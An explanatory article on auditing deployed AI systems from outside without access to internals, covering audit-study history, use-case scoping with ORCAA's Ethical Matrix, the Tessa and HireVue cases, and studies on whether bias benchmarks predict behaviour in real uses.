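# Auditing AI systems by use case without access to model internals

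## What it means to audit an AI system from outside

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of whether the system fits a claim, expectation or standard. Auditors have checked whether a search engine favours one political party, whether face-analysis software makes more mistakes on darker skin, and whether chatbots give correct information about abortion law. An outside auditor does this without seeing the system's code, training data or weights (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour). The auditor sends inputs, records the outputs, and infers from their pattern how the system treats people.

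This is close to the definition in *Auditing AI*, a short book published in April 2026 by the Marquand House Collective, a group of eleven specialists from computing, law, policy, social science and journalism. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes the book's definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that bear on a system. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who co-wrote the book, makes the lack of inside access part of the definition. In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Metaxa describes an audit as a way to infer how a system works, and what social effects it has, from its outputs alone. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reports that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, with some laws using the word for a company's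 assessment of itself and others for a rigorous review by independent people who can see the relevant data.

### Benchmarks, internal reviews and financial audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with desired outputs, such as a few hundred exam questions and their answer key. It yields a score that people can compare across models. An auditor may use one, but must first decide what the system ought to do, for whom, and whether a high score would be evidence of that. CDT (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, places benchmarks at the narrow end of a range of assessments. Their advantage is that a score against a defined standard can push people to act. At the broad end, assessors work through a ready-made list of possible harms to avoid missing obvious ones. In between, they investigate one harm with several methods, which can reveal shortcomings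 in the established measures.

An internal review is a company's examination of its own system. Staff can see what outsiders cannot and can do the work before release, but they are less independent. Diakopoulos suggests calling a product team's examination of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an "audit". NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency, acknowledges that companies may judge themselves too leniently, but that pressure to share internal findings with outsiders may make their self-examination less thorough.

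Even an honest internal review can miss problems. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Twitter, which said it had tested its photo-cropping algorithm for bias before using it. Users then found that the algorithm focused on white faces and cropped out Black ones, because they were using it in ways the company's testers had not anticipated.

A company under financial audit must give the auditor its records, but AI auditors usually work without the company's consent or cooperation, which makes their job harder. Metaxa names this as the key difference between the two practices. Both aim at accountability, but the methods of outside AI auditing come mainly from field experiments that social scientists ran on employers and landlords.

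### What the auditor can see

Black-box access means that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Diakopoulos treats it as the minimum for examining a model. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect or alter the model's weights and internal activity. Diakopoulos calls access to documents and development records "outside-the-box" access. These records include the training data and, more broadly, design documents and internal test results. An auditor might have these records but not the weights, or the reverse.

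How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Sending a chatbot messages may be enough to find out whether it gives worse advice to people who write in halting English. Diakopoulos gives a case where messages are not enough. An auditor who wants to know whether further training would undo a model's safety guardrails benefits from having the weights, because the test involves retraining the model and seeing whether the guardrails hold. Researchers disagree about the extent to which black-box access is enough.

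Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what kind of access the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit important context such as the evaluators' level and type of access, backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

### The model and the product

Suppose a housing association puts a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and eviction notices. It pays a developer for access to a language model, writes a page of standing instructions for it, connects it to a tool that searches the association's policy documents, and adds a chat window. The association is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, search tool, settings and interface that tenants use.

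Someone who sends questions straight to the developer's model is testing something that no tenant uses. The model alone might give a vague answer about notice periods where the chatbot, which has the right document, gives a correct one. But even a good model will repeat an outdated rule if the search tool keeps finding last year's policy, and an instruction to keep replies short may make it leave out how a tenant can appeal. Findings about the chatbot can also go out of date, because the developer may replace the model, or the association may rewrite the instructions, without any visible change to the chat window.

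Diakopoulos therefore distinguishes between audits of a model, audits of an application, and audits of governance, which examine how an organisation runs the system and who knew what about its faults. An audit of the whole chatbot may need cooperation from two companies, because the association can show auditors its instructions and documents, but only the developer can give them access to the model's internals.

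### From landlords to airlines to search engines

Outside auditing began in the 1940s, when activists started visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa. After Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent teams of testers, for example one white English, one Black English and one immigrant, to apply for the same housing or jobs and see who succeeded. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the name "audit study" to research on racial discrimination in housing by government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s.

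Two human testers always differ in more than race, so later researchers often sent written applications instead. In the best-known example, summarised by Head and Metaxa, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, varying the name on the résumés. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. The design is deliberately simple. Researchers assign names at random, so they can attribute a difference in replies to the name, and they can report the result as a percentage that a judge will understand.

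An early audit of a computer system came from the airline industry. American Airlines launched SABRE, its automated booking system, in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using its terminals to book seats on most airlines. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list. They then chose ranking criteria that matched features of American's own flights, such as its connecting points, a practice they called "screen science". Agents and competitors began to see American flights listed above shorter, cheaper alternatives.

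The rival airlines, Metaxa says, compiled data on these patterns in the search results, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and testified that preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created the system. Sandvig and colleagues say he testified before Congress, while HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book, says he testified before the Board. In 1984 the Board required every reservation system to disclose to anyone who asked the criteria it used to order flights and the weight it gave to each. The competitors had thus detected the bias from the listings alone, before the Board ordered the algorithm disclosed.

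Sandvig and colleagues opened their 2014 paper with this case and asked how the public could scrutinise internet platforms that disclose nothing of the kind. They proposed to carry the audit study over to software under the name "algorithm audit". The target changes in the process. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually. An audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google, whose share of searches reached 98% in some countries, and a company of that size can organise opposition to the auditor. Because platforms personalise what they show, a few searches by one person also reveal little, and a useful audit needs a large number of tests. The paper set out five designs:

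- **Code audit.** Researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it, as the 1984 rule made possible for SABRE.
- **Noninvasive user audit.** Researchers ask users what they did and saw on a platform, or collect their searches and results, without interfering in what they do.
- **Scraping audit.** A program sends repeated queries to the platform and records the results, without posing as an ordinary user.
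- **Sock puppet audit.** Programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts, so that researchers can control how the supposed users differ.
- **Crowdsourced or collaborative audit.** Paid workers or volunteers act as the testers, carry out set tasks on the platform and send back what they saw.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that the code audit, seemingly the most direct of these methods, would work. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets. Even with the code, a reader will not find a line that instructs the program to discriminate, since the harm may appear only when the algorithm runs on particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. User surveys depend on faulty memories, and Sandvig and colleagues feared that scraping and sock puppets would break US computer-misuse law. They thought the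 crowdsourced audit the most promising, largely because a real person using a website is unlikely to break that law.

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed research up to 2020. Of more than 500 papers, 62 were empirical studies that looked for harmful behaviour in a public system. Of these, 25 studied search engines, 12 advertising, 8 recommendation systems, 5 pricing, 5 computer vision, 4 criminal justice, 2 language processing and 1 mapping. The most common concern was distortion, with 29 studies, many of them about partisan slant or false information in search results. Discrimination was next with 21 studies, one of which found that a commercial face-analysis system had an error rate of 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.5% on darker-skinned women. The remaining studies looked at wrong classifications (7) and the misuse of personal information or other people's content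 (5).

Those numbers describe a period when the systems most people encountered were ones that ranked, priced or targeted things. Head and Metaxa's 2026 slides already have a separate heading for language models, with audits of their hiring recommendations, the filters that moderate their content, and their answers on abortion law.

### The steps of an audit

Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, also co-wrote *Auditing AI*. The book covers how people design audits, interpret the results and use them, and ends with the institutions that auditing needs. According to HASTAC, one of its first examples is a scoring system for prioritizing patients for kidney transplants. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race, and questioned which predictors it used and how its designers had chosen them. They could measure the differences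 with statistics, but deciding which were acceptable meant arguing about who should get the chance to live longer.

Head and Metaxa break the design stage into choices, drawing on a 2021 survey that Metaxa wrote with several colleagues. The auditor first picks an attribute along which treatment might differ, a topic and a platform. For the housing association these could be the tenant's first language, eviction notices and the website's chatbot. Then come the practical decisions:

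- **Timing.** The auditor can test once, test at two points, or keep testing over months.
- **Collection and labelling.** Someone can type the questions by hand or a program can send them, and people or another model must then label each reply, for example as right or wrong.
- **Analysis.** The auditor can compare replies in matched pairs, or score them against answers already known to be correct.
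- **Reporting.** The findings can go to an academic journal, to the public or directly to the company.

Legal and ethical questions run through all of these choices.

Drawing on the book, Diakopoulos advises that in a strong audit, the auditors make clear which questions they asked and which they left out, what thresholds they applied, and where their data or sampling fell short. A company has less room to dispute a finding when the auditor has already stated its limits.

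Auditors have little control over what happens after an audit. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. *Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department did not reach a settlement until 2022, for about $115,000, although Facebook also had to remove the feature responsible and submit to regular independent audits. The book Guillaud discusses presents such cases as proof of what audits can do for fairness. Guillaud concludes instead that audits are slow and difficult and lead to little punishment for the companies at fault, but still considers them the least bad tool available.

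Outside auditors can use several kinds of evidence to assess a single use of a system. Paired tests apply the method of the résumé experiment to software. The auditor changes only a cue to the person's identity and compares the outputs. Question sets with known right answers measure how often the system is wrong, and for whom. Users, affected people and red teams (testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) find failures that no one anticipated. Auditors can also study records of real decisions. In 2016, ProPublica analysed scores from COMPAS, a tool that US judges use to gauge whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it was more likely to rate white defendants than Black ones as low risk.

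## Fixing the use case, the people affected and the purpose

Before gathering evidence, an auditor has to decide what to audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the auditing firm ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) in 2016, argues that auditors should audit a use case. A use case is one deployed use of a system, defined by who uses it, on or for whom, where, and for what purpose.

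### One score, two audits

*Auditing as policy* (O'Neil, 2023), a memo for the OECD's competition committee, gives the example of a score that estimates a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. The person's doctor might use the score to help them stay well, while a potential employer might use it as a pretext for not hiring them. The same score can hurt people in different ways in these two cases, so the two audits would look very different.

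An auditor of the doctor's tool would mostly look for mistakes. Patients wrongly rated as low-risk may miss early treatment, and those wrongly rated as high-risk may have needless tests. When the employer uses the tool, even correct scores do harm, because an applicant who is likely to develop diabetes loses the job. A more accurate score would help the doctor's patients, but it would also help the employer find and reject people at risk. An auditor therefore cannot judge from accuracy alone whether the score is harmful.

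This argument makes general-purpose systems hard to audit. O'Neil writes that her method works well for something narrow, such as a hiring algorithm, but that ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed "are not auditable, at least not comprehensively". People use ChatGPT for tax questions, homework and medical worries, and each use could hurt a different set of people. She advises choosing pairs of a group and a concern where the stakes are high, such as teenagers and the disordered eating that can come from using social media, and dealing with them one at a time. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an ORCAA article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, similarly argues that language models are hard to audit more because people apply them to so many things than because they are technically complex, and that auditors should start with the uses where the stakes are highest.

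If harm depends on the use, a law cannot describe every acceptable algorithm in detail. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, her statement to a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) writes that no single checklist can establish whether every AI system is safe, but that auditors can still assess any particular system reliably. She compares the auditor's job to designing a cockpit, because a pilot needs different dials from the driver of a car or train.

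Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss the case for auditing the organisations that build AI instead of individual models. Such an audit could examine things that affect every use, such as how a developer responds to reports of failures, but it would not show whether one charity's chatbot gives dangerous advice to visitors to its website.

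### The Ethical Matrix

ORCAA fills in a table called the Ethical Matrix to work out who could be hurt in a use case, and how. Each row is a stakeholder, meaning anyone the system's use can help or hurt, and each column is a concern.

Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at the University of Nottingham, devised the original ethical matrix for debates about food and farming. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019) explains that the rows of Mepham's matrix are interest groups, such as consumers, food producers, farm animals and the environment. The columns are always wellbeing, autonomy and justice, which correspond roughly to utilitarian ethics, Kant's ethics and John Rawls's theory of fairness. O'Neil keeps the rows but lets the stakeholders supply the columns.

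*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* illustrates the method with a payments company whose algorithm looks for fraud. The steps are as follows.

1. Fix the use case. The auditor finds out where and when people use the system, who they are, and what decisions they make with it. Here the algorithm reviews every transaction, and when it flags one, the company blocks the payment and freezes the customer's account.
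2. List the stakeholders. They include the system's builders, its deployer, its users and anyone else it affects. If members of a group have different concerns, the group gets more than one row. O'Neil, in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, gives older job candidates their own row in the matrix for a hiring algorithm, because they worry about ageism.
3. Ask representatives of each group how the system could fail for them and how that would harm them, and then how it could succeed and benefit them. The auditor describes the system as simply as possible, so nobody needs technical knowledge. The answers become the columns. A wrongly blocked payment is a major headache for customers and a moderate worry for the company, which loses business. Missed fraud hurts the company, while honest customers are indifferent to it.
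4. Judge how serious each concern is for each group. This depends on how likely the failure is, how many people it would harm, and how badly. The auditor uses existing data where possible, and also checks for legal limits such as a ban on discrimination.
5. Colour the cells. Red means that a stakeholder could suffer grave harm, or that the system breaks a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow means that the cell raises some ethical worries. Green means that the system does what the stakeholder wants and raises no worries.
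6. Look at the whole table and consider how to balance the groups' concerns, then keep revising it. If the payments company flags fewer transactions, for example, it will freeze fewer honest customers' accounts but miss more fraud. ORCAA recommends a first draft while the system is still in design, or at the latest when it goes into use, because new groups and new worries tend to appear later.

ORCAA gives no formula for combining likelihood, number of people affected and depth of harm, so the colour is a judgement. A failure that would slightly annoy a million people and one that would kill a single person could each be rated red or yellow, depending on who is discussing them.

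The auditor starts with the concerns in the red cells, but one concern can be measured in several ways. O'Neil's memo gives the example of a hiring algorithm that scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, from which managers choose whom to interview. An auditor concerned about bias against women could compare women's and men's average scores, their shares of each tier, or how often managers interview them. The average scores might differ only slightly while the interview rates differ a lot, if many women fall just below the top tier. The choice of measure also determines which records the auditor has to request.

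### A worked example: Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) is a large US nonprofit that supports people with eating disorders. In May 2023 it took a chatbot called Tessa off its website after screenshots on Instagram showed it giving diet advice, such as keeping to a "safe daily calorie deficit". Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An outside company, X2AI (now called Cass), had built Tessa.

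*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* sketches an Ethical Matrix for Tessa as a thought experiment. ORCAA imagined the stakeholders and their concerns, and notes that a real matrix would require interviews with representatives of each group. The five stakeholders are visitors who chat with Tessa, visitors who have an eating disorder, NEDA, X2AI, and the psychologists and other practitioners who treat eating disorders. Visitors with an eating disorder get their own row because bad advice could make them relapse.

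| Concern | Who it matters to most | Who else it matters to | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that deepens an eating disorder or triggers a relapse | Visitors with eating disorders (red) | Other stakeholders (yellow) | Red teaming |
| Loss of trust in NEDA after a public failure | NEDA (red) | Practitioners, who would lose a resource, and X2AI, which could lose a customer (yellow) | Red teaming |
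| Helpful, evidence-based advice | Everyone | | Questions with known right answers |
| Savings on staff | NEDA | | Comparison with the old helpline |

For the first red cell, ORCAA proposes red teaming. It recommends that red teams cover at least every red cell, so they would also test for the loss of trust. The two tests would overlap, because harmful advice would damage NEDA's reputation. But the damage also depends on how NEDA reacts, so an auditor could check how soon its staff would hear about a bad answer and whether they could switch Tessa off.

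To check that the advice is accurate, NEDA could write a set of questions with correct answers, update it regularly and test Tessa on it at intervals. It would set in advance the targets Tessa had to meet to enter or stay in service.

The last comparison is with the human helpline that Tessa was supposed to replace. NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. According to Fortune (2023), six paid employees oversaw about 200 volunteers. NEDA closed it after the staff decided to unionise. NEDA denied that the union was the reason and cited growing legal liability and longer waits, but former workers called the closure anti-union, as Fortune (2023) reported a few days later.

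ORCAA includes benefits in the matrix partly so that an organisation can check that a new system works at least as well as the old one. This would have been a hard test for Tessa to pass. More and more of the helpline's callers were in crisis. In *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders* (Wells, 2023), staff member Abbie Harper said that callers often asked whether they were talking to a real person, and that nobody hung up on learning that they were. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the team that first built Tessa, told Fortune that it was never meant to provide a "listening ear". Tessa could have answered every factual question correctly and still been a poor replacement for many callers. A fair comparison would also have to count the helpline's failings, including people waiting too long or giving up.

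O'Neil still makes this argument. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she recommends running the human and computer versions in parallel before replacing one with the other. The comparison forces an organisation to decide what it means for either to work well. She says schools that adopted a teacher-rating algorithm skipped it partly because they could not agree which of their existing evaluation methods was best.

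*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* says that an audit of this kind could have prevented Tessa's failure, but that depends on which version of Tessa the auditor tested. In an NPR story carried by WYSU (2023), Fitzsimmons-Craft said that the version her team had studied could only choose from prewritten responses. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that an upgrade in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new replies. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had made the change without NEDA's knowledge or approval. Rauws said that the change was part of NEDA's contract, according to Michigan Public (2023). NEDA said in a statement published with Cheddar's *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". An audit before the upgrade would probably have found nothing like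 the diet advice, and its result would not have applied to the chatbot that people were using in May 2023.

### Writing the scope down

Disputes like this are easier to avoid if the auditor writes down the scope before testing anything. For Tessa, a written scope would have needed at least these items:

- Configuration: the version of Tessa on NEDA's website on a given date, whether it could generate new replies, and which changes would require a new audit.
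- Users: everyone who could open the chat window, including people in crisis, even if NEDA intended Tessa for others.
- Affected population: people with eating disorders above all, but also those who treat them, callers who would lose the helpline, and the helpline's staff.
- Purpose: whether Tessa was there to teach coping skills or to replace the helpline. It could do well at the first and badly at the second.
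- Exclusions: whatever the auditor did not examine, for example how Cass stored the conversations, with the reason for leaving it out.
- Comparison system: the helpline as it ran in 2022, including its waiting times and mistakes.

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited a product from HireVue, which sells software that assesses job candidates. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) gives the audit's scope and defines the use case as ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers, including on college campuses. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions and played psychometric games. The software scored them on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

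The description says that this was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms and that it left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict results that a particular client cares about, such as sales or performance reviews. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own statements about data security and about whether it had made the promised improvements. ORCAA considered whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers would have given, and concluded that they did. The description does not name a software version, so a reader cannot tell which later releases the findings apply to.

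### Who speaks for people who are not in the room

In the Tessa sketch, ORCAA left out the helpline's staff and volunteers, who were stakeholders by its own definition because Tessa was taking over their work. This mistake is easy to make in a thought experiment because nobody from the missing group is there to object.

Real interviews help, but the auditor still has to choose whom to interview. In the HireVue audit, the firm Integrate Advisors represented neuro-atypical candidates, and two organisations, Jopwell and re:work, represented minority candidates. Before the audit, Integrate Advisors had checked HireVue's interview questions for phrases that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand. That work gave it useful knowledge of the product but made it less of an outsider. ORCAA did not list individual candidates among the people it consulted, though HireVue's chief data scientist,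 Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA had interviewed some.

In these conversations, stakeholders raised the concern that the assessments might not work for everybody. This prompted HireVue to examine the roughly 5% of videos that its software set aside for a human to score because they contained too little speech. The share of videos set aside differed between ethnic groups. A major cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began to score these answers by algorithm, and the gap closed. ORCAA does not report whether the affected candidates did better or worse as a result.

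The stakeholders also asked about people who never complete an assessment. HireVue's records suggested that some groups were more likely to give up partway through, but could not show who had decided not to start. An audit based only on completed assessments would miss both the people who gave up and those who never started.

*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* concedes that auditors cannot find a representative for every perspective, and proposes revising the matrix when they discover a missing group. O'Neil's memo also recommends that an ethical review board with many stakeholders draw up the first list. Both measures help only if somebody notices what is missing. Mepham's version has an advantage here because its fixed columns and standard rows cover questions that participants might not think of. Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, give the example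 of a hormone that increases cows' milk yield by up to 15% but raises their risk of a painful udder inflammation by at least 15–45%. A European Commission report found that animal welfare did not seem to have been an issue when the United States was deciding about the hormone. Mepham's matrix includes a row for animals by default, so anyone using it would have to consider their welfare or deliberately leave the cell blank.

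### Starting from a list of possible faults

In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan propose an instrument that combines the two approaches. Like O'Neil's, it starts with the context. The auditor asks what the algorithm is for, who deploys it and what they think it is for, how people use its outputs, whether a human can intervene, and how often it changes. They point out that even a loan-risk tool without statistical bias can do harm if loan officers use its scores badly.

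The auditor then lists the stakeholders' interests and, separately, scores the algorithm on 13 standard metrics. These cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, security, and direct impacts such as the potential for abuse. In a "relevancy matrix", the auditor records how much a poor score on each metric would threaten each interest.

Their example is software that grades students' essays. A student has an interest in privacy and in not suffering discrimination. Bias in the grades hardly threatens the student's privacy but is highly relevant to discrimination. Secrecy about how the company uses the essays is highly relevant to privacy. It is also moderately relevant to discrimination, because the company might use the essays to update the software and so compound an existing bias. The auditor looks for metrics that are highly relevant to someone's interests and on which the algorithm scores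 badly.

O'Neil's cells combine how likely a failure is with how much it would matter. Brown and colleagues assess the software's performance separately from its importance to people. Different teams can therefore work on the two parts, and an auditor can reuse some of the work when the same algorithm is used in another setting. If the diabetes score moved from the doctor to the employer, it would keep its accuracy rating, but the auditor would have to judge its relevance again.

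The standard list also includes checks that stakeholders may not raise, such as whether the system gives the same answer to the same input on different days. Some of the metrics need inside access. An outsider can test whether answers are stable, but usually cannot find out how efficiently the software uses data or how well a company protects the data it stores. The instrument also covers only negative impacts, so an auditor who used it on Tessa would find ways the chatbot could hurt visitors, but would need another method to decide whether it was better than the helpline.

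### Who settles conflicts between rows

A completed matrix shows which concerns are serious, but not what to do when helping one group hurts another. If Tessa refused to discuss food at all, it would be safer for visitors with eating disorders but less useful to everyone else who came with a question.

Schroeder and Palmer raised this problem with Mepham's matrix. With the milk hormone, they noted that cows suffer, farmers who object to the hormone lose money and may feel pressure to use it, and farmers who do not object earn more. Counting the cells gives three points against the hormone and one in favour, but this gives a minor harm the same weight as a grave one. Ranking the principles in advance, for instance by always putting autonomy above wellbeing, would favour one moral theory over the others, although the matrix is supposed to accommodate several. They concluded that the matrix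 is good for finding the relevant facts but cannot be used to weigh them, and that the stakeholders would have to discuss the decision and vote if necessary. Animals and young children cannot take part in either.

O'Neil's colours allow some weighing, since they separate grave harms from lesser ones. She accepts that the judgements are subjective and that other participants would reach different ones. She calls the matrix "not a perfect tool" and says it is meant to make sure that nobody has ignored an obvious problem. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* says that the auditor should locate and measure problems, and that the organisation's leaders should decide whether to use the system, following their own rules and the law.

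The problem with the ethical matrix is that the organisation has its own row. NEDA would have weighed the money it saved against the danger to its visitors. In the HireVue audit, ORCAA interviewed outside groups about their concerns, but then discussed the completed matrix with HireVue to choose the most pressing concerns. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* quotes O'Neil as saying that the matrix "shows you who is in power". Outsiders can only see this if someone publishes the matrix, and ORCAA's description of the HireVue audit does not include it.

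### When the use changes

A system's use can change after an audit even if nobody changes the software. Suppose an auditor approves the diabetes score for use by doctors, and the company that produces it later starts selling it to employers. Every finding about its accuracy may still be true, but the matrix did not include job applicants.

O'Neil proposes to keep revising the matrix and to monitor the system while it is in use. This works for concerns already in the matrix, such as a rise in harmful answers from Tessa. It is less likely to reveal a new purpose, because the people affected by that purpose have no row and nobody is measuring what happens to them. Brown and colleagues ask auditors to look beyond the stated purpose and consider how someone could abuse the algorithm, although they admit that this does not fit neatly into their framework. An auditor could at least list the most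 likely misuses in the scope and state that a new group of users, or a new decision that relies on the output, calls for another audit.

### Can a client leave out the worst harm?

A company that hires an auditor may prefer to have its safest product examined. The audit can then be accurate and still mislead people about the company's other products.

Critics accused HireVue of something like this. In a press release, HireVue (2021) announced that ORCAA had found its assessments to "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and described the audited product as "a representative use case". ORCAA described the case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, because difficult examples teach more. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked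 to focus on a single use case. The narrow scope seems to have been ORCAA's idea, but HireVue helped choose the use case. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls the audit "highly limited" and objects that it did not cover the types of model most likely to be biased. The custom assessments that ORCAA excluded are plausibly among them, since some predicted performance reviews, which Brookings warns can reflect a workplace's past prejudices as well as a person's ability. Brookings contrasts the audit with one of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined seven models, some of them picked at random from those of recent clients, and did not tell the company beforehand what the examination would involve. Brookings recommends that auditors sample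 a vendor's models at random, separately for each type if necessary, and be paid before they deliver the results.

O'Neil has addressed the general problem of paid audits, though not this case. She told The Markup that she most often loses jobs because lawyers advise companies not to look for problems they may be unable to fix, since the companies could then no longer plead ignorance. In AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, she says that her clients tend to have good algorithms, and that only enforced federal regulation would bring in the companies with the most destructive ones. In July 2026 she told the Super Data Science Podcast that some of her competitors will write whatever a client wants to hear. She wants auditors to publish their methods and code even when the results stay private, and to use many measures, because a company can game a single one.

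Publishing the method would let others check how an auditor measured bias, but a client could still offer an easy case unless someone else chose it. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It lists the protected groups, such as those defined by race, sex or disability, and these became the rows of the matrix. The state's insurance division, with ORCAA's help, chose to begin with life insurance, and specifically with differences by race and ethnicity in decisions about whom to cover and at what price. This scope is as narrow as that of the HireVue audit, but the insurers did not choose it. Auditors who work without a company's consent can also choose the use case themselves.

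## Whether general test scores predict behaviour in a particular use

Auditing each use separately is slow, and auditors could skip most of that work if general tests predicted how a system behaves in each use. The housing association could choose the model with the best published bias score and expect it to treat tenants fairly. Several studies have checked whether such scores predict behaviour in particular uses, and most found that they do so poorly or not at all. Nearly all of these studies measured bias, so it is less clear whether, for example, a model's score on a medical exam predicts the accuracy of a hospital's chatbot.

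### One bias test and three writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Bias in Language Models*. They checked whether a language model's scores on a common test of whether it associates jobs with men or women matched its behaviour when it wrote longer texts.

The standard test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and records the probability that the next word is male, such as "his", or female, such as "her". Lum and colleagues ran it on 40 occupations, half of them mostly female and half mostly male. They then gave the models three tasks based on common uses of chatbots:

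- **Bedtime stories.** The model writes about a child who grows up to have the job. Stereotyped stories could affect which jobs children think are open to them.
- **User personas.** The model invents a customer with the job, as product designers do when they plan for different users. If all the invented engineers are men, designers may overlook what women need.
- **Language exercises.** The model writes a short paragraph about someone with the job, full of pronouns, for a person learning English.

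Each model wrote at least 30 texts per job for each task, and the researchers counted a text as male or female by its pronouns. They scored the standard test and the writing tasks on the same three measures. Let *m* be the probability of a male result for a job, and *f* the probability of a female one.

- **Neutrality** is the average size of the gap between *m* and *f*, whichever is larger.
- **Skew** is the average of *m* − *f*, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out.
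- **Stereotype** is the average probability of the gender that is more common in the job, minus the probability of the other.

Suppose a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of engineers men. Its neutrality score is 0.8, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. If it instead makes 90% of each group men, its neutrality score stays at 0.8, but its skew rises to 0.8 and its stereotype score falls to 0.

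The researchers ran the standard test and all the writing tasks on seven models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM. They ran only the writing tasks on GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, because those models' providers did not give them access to next-word probabilities. Auditors with black-box access often lack these probabilities too.

For each task and measure, the researchers ranked the seven models by their standard scores and by their writing scores, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation. A value of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

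| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the standard test to pick the least biased of the seven models would have picked the wrong one in all nine comparisons, while a random pick would be right about one time in seven.

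The study covered only seven models from two families. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could not rule out a moderate relationship. The researchers also treated the model with the lowest skew score as the least biased, which is odd because a model that wrote only about women would have ranked best. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there "may not yet be evidence to justify" using standard tests as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

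Results on one writing task also barely predicted results on another. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. Making a test more realistic may therefore not be enough if the test imitates a different use from the one the auditor cares about.

The researchers tried ten versions of the standard test and ten of each writing task on the Llama models to check whether their wording explained the results. Rewording changed the standard scores more than the writing scores, and the correlations stayed low. But the researchers wrote all the prompts themselves and did not measure whether the stories affected any children.

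### Studies since 2024

All nine models are several generations old, so their rankings no longer matter to anyone choosing a model. Researchers have since studied related questions with newer models.

Some studies suggest that there is no single "general bias score" to carry over to a particular use. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked the same models with several widely used methods and got different rankings. An organisation that wanted the least biased model would first have to decide which method to rely on. *BiAxisBias* (2026) proposes averaging a model's results over a planned range of tasks and wordings. This makes the score depend less on any one prompt, but the paper describes the average as a proxy for behaviour across plausible test conditions, not as a truth about the model.

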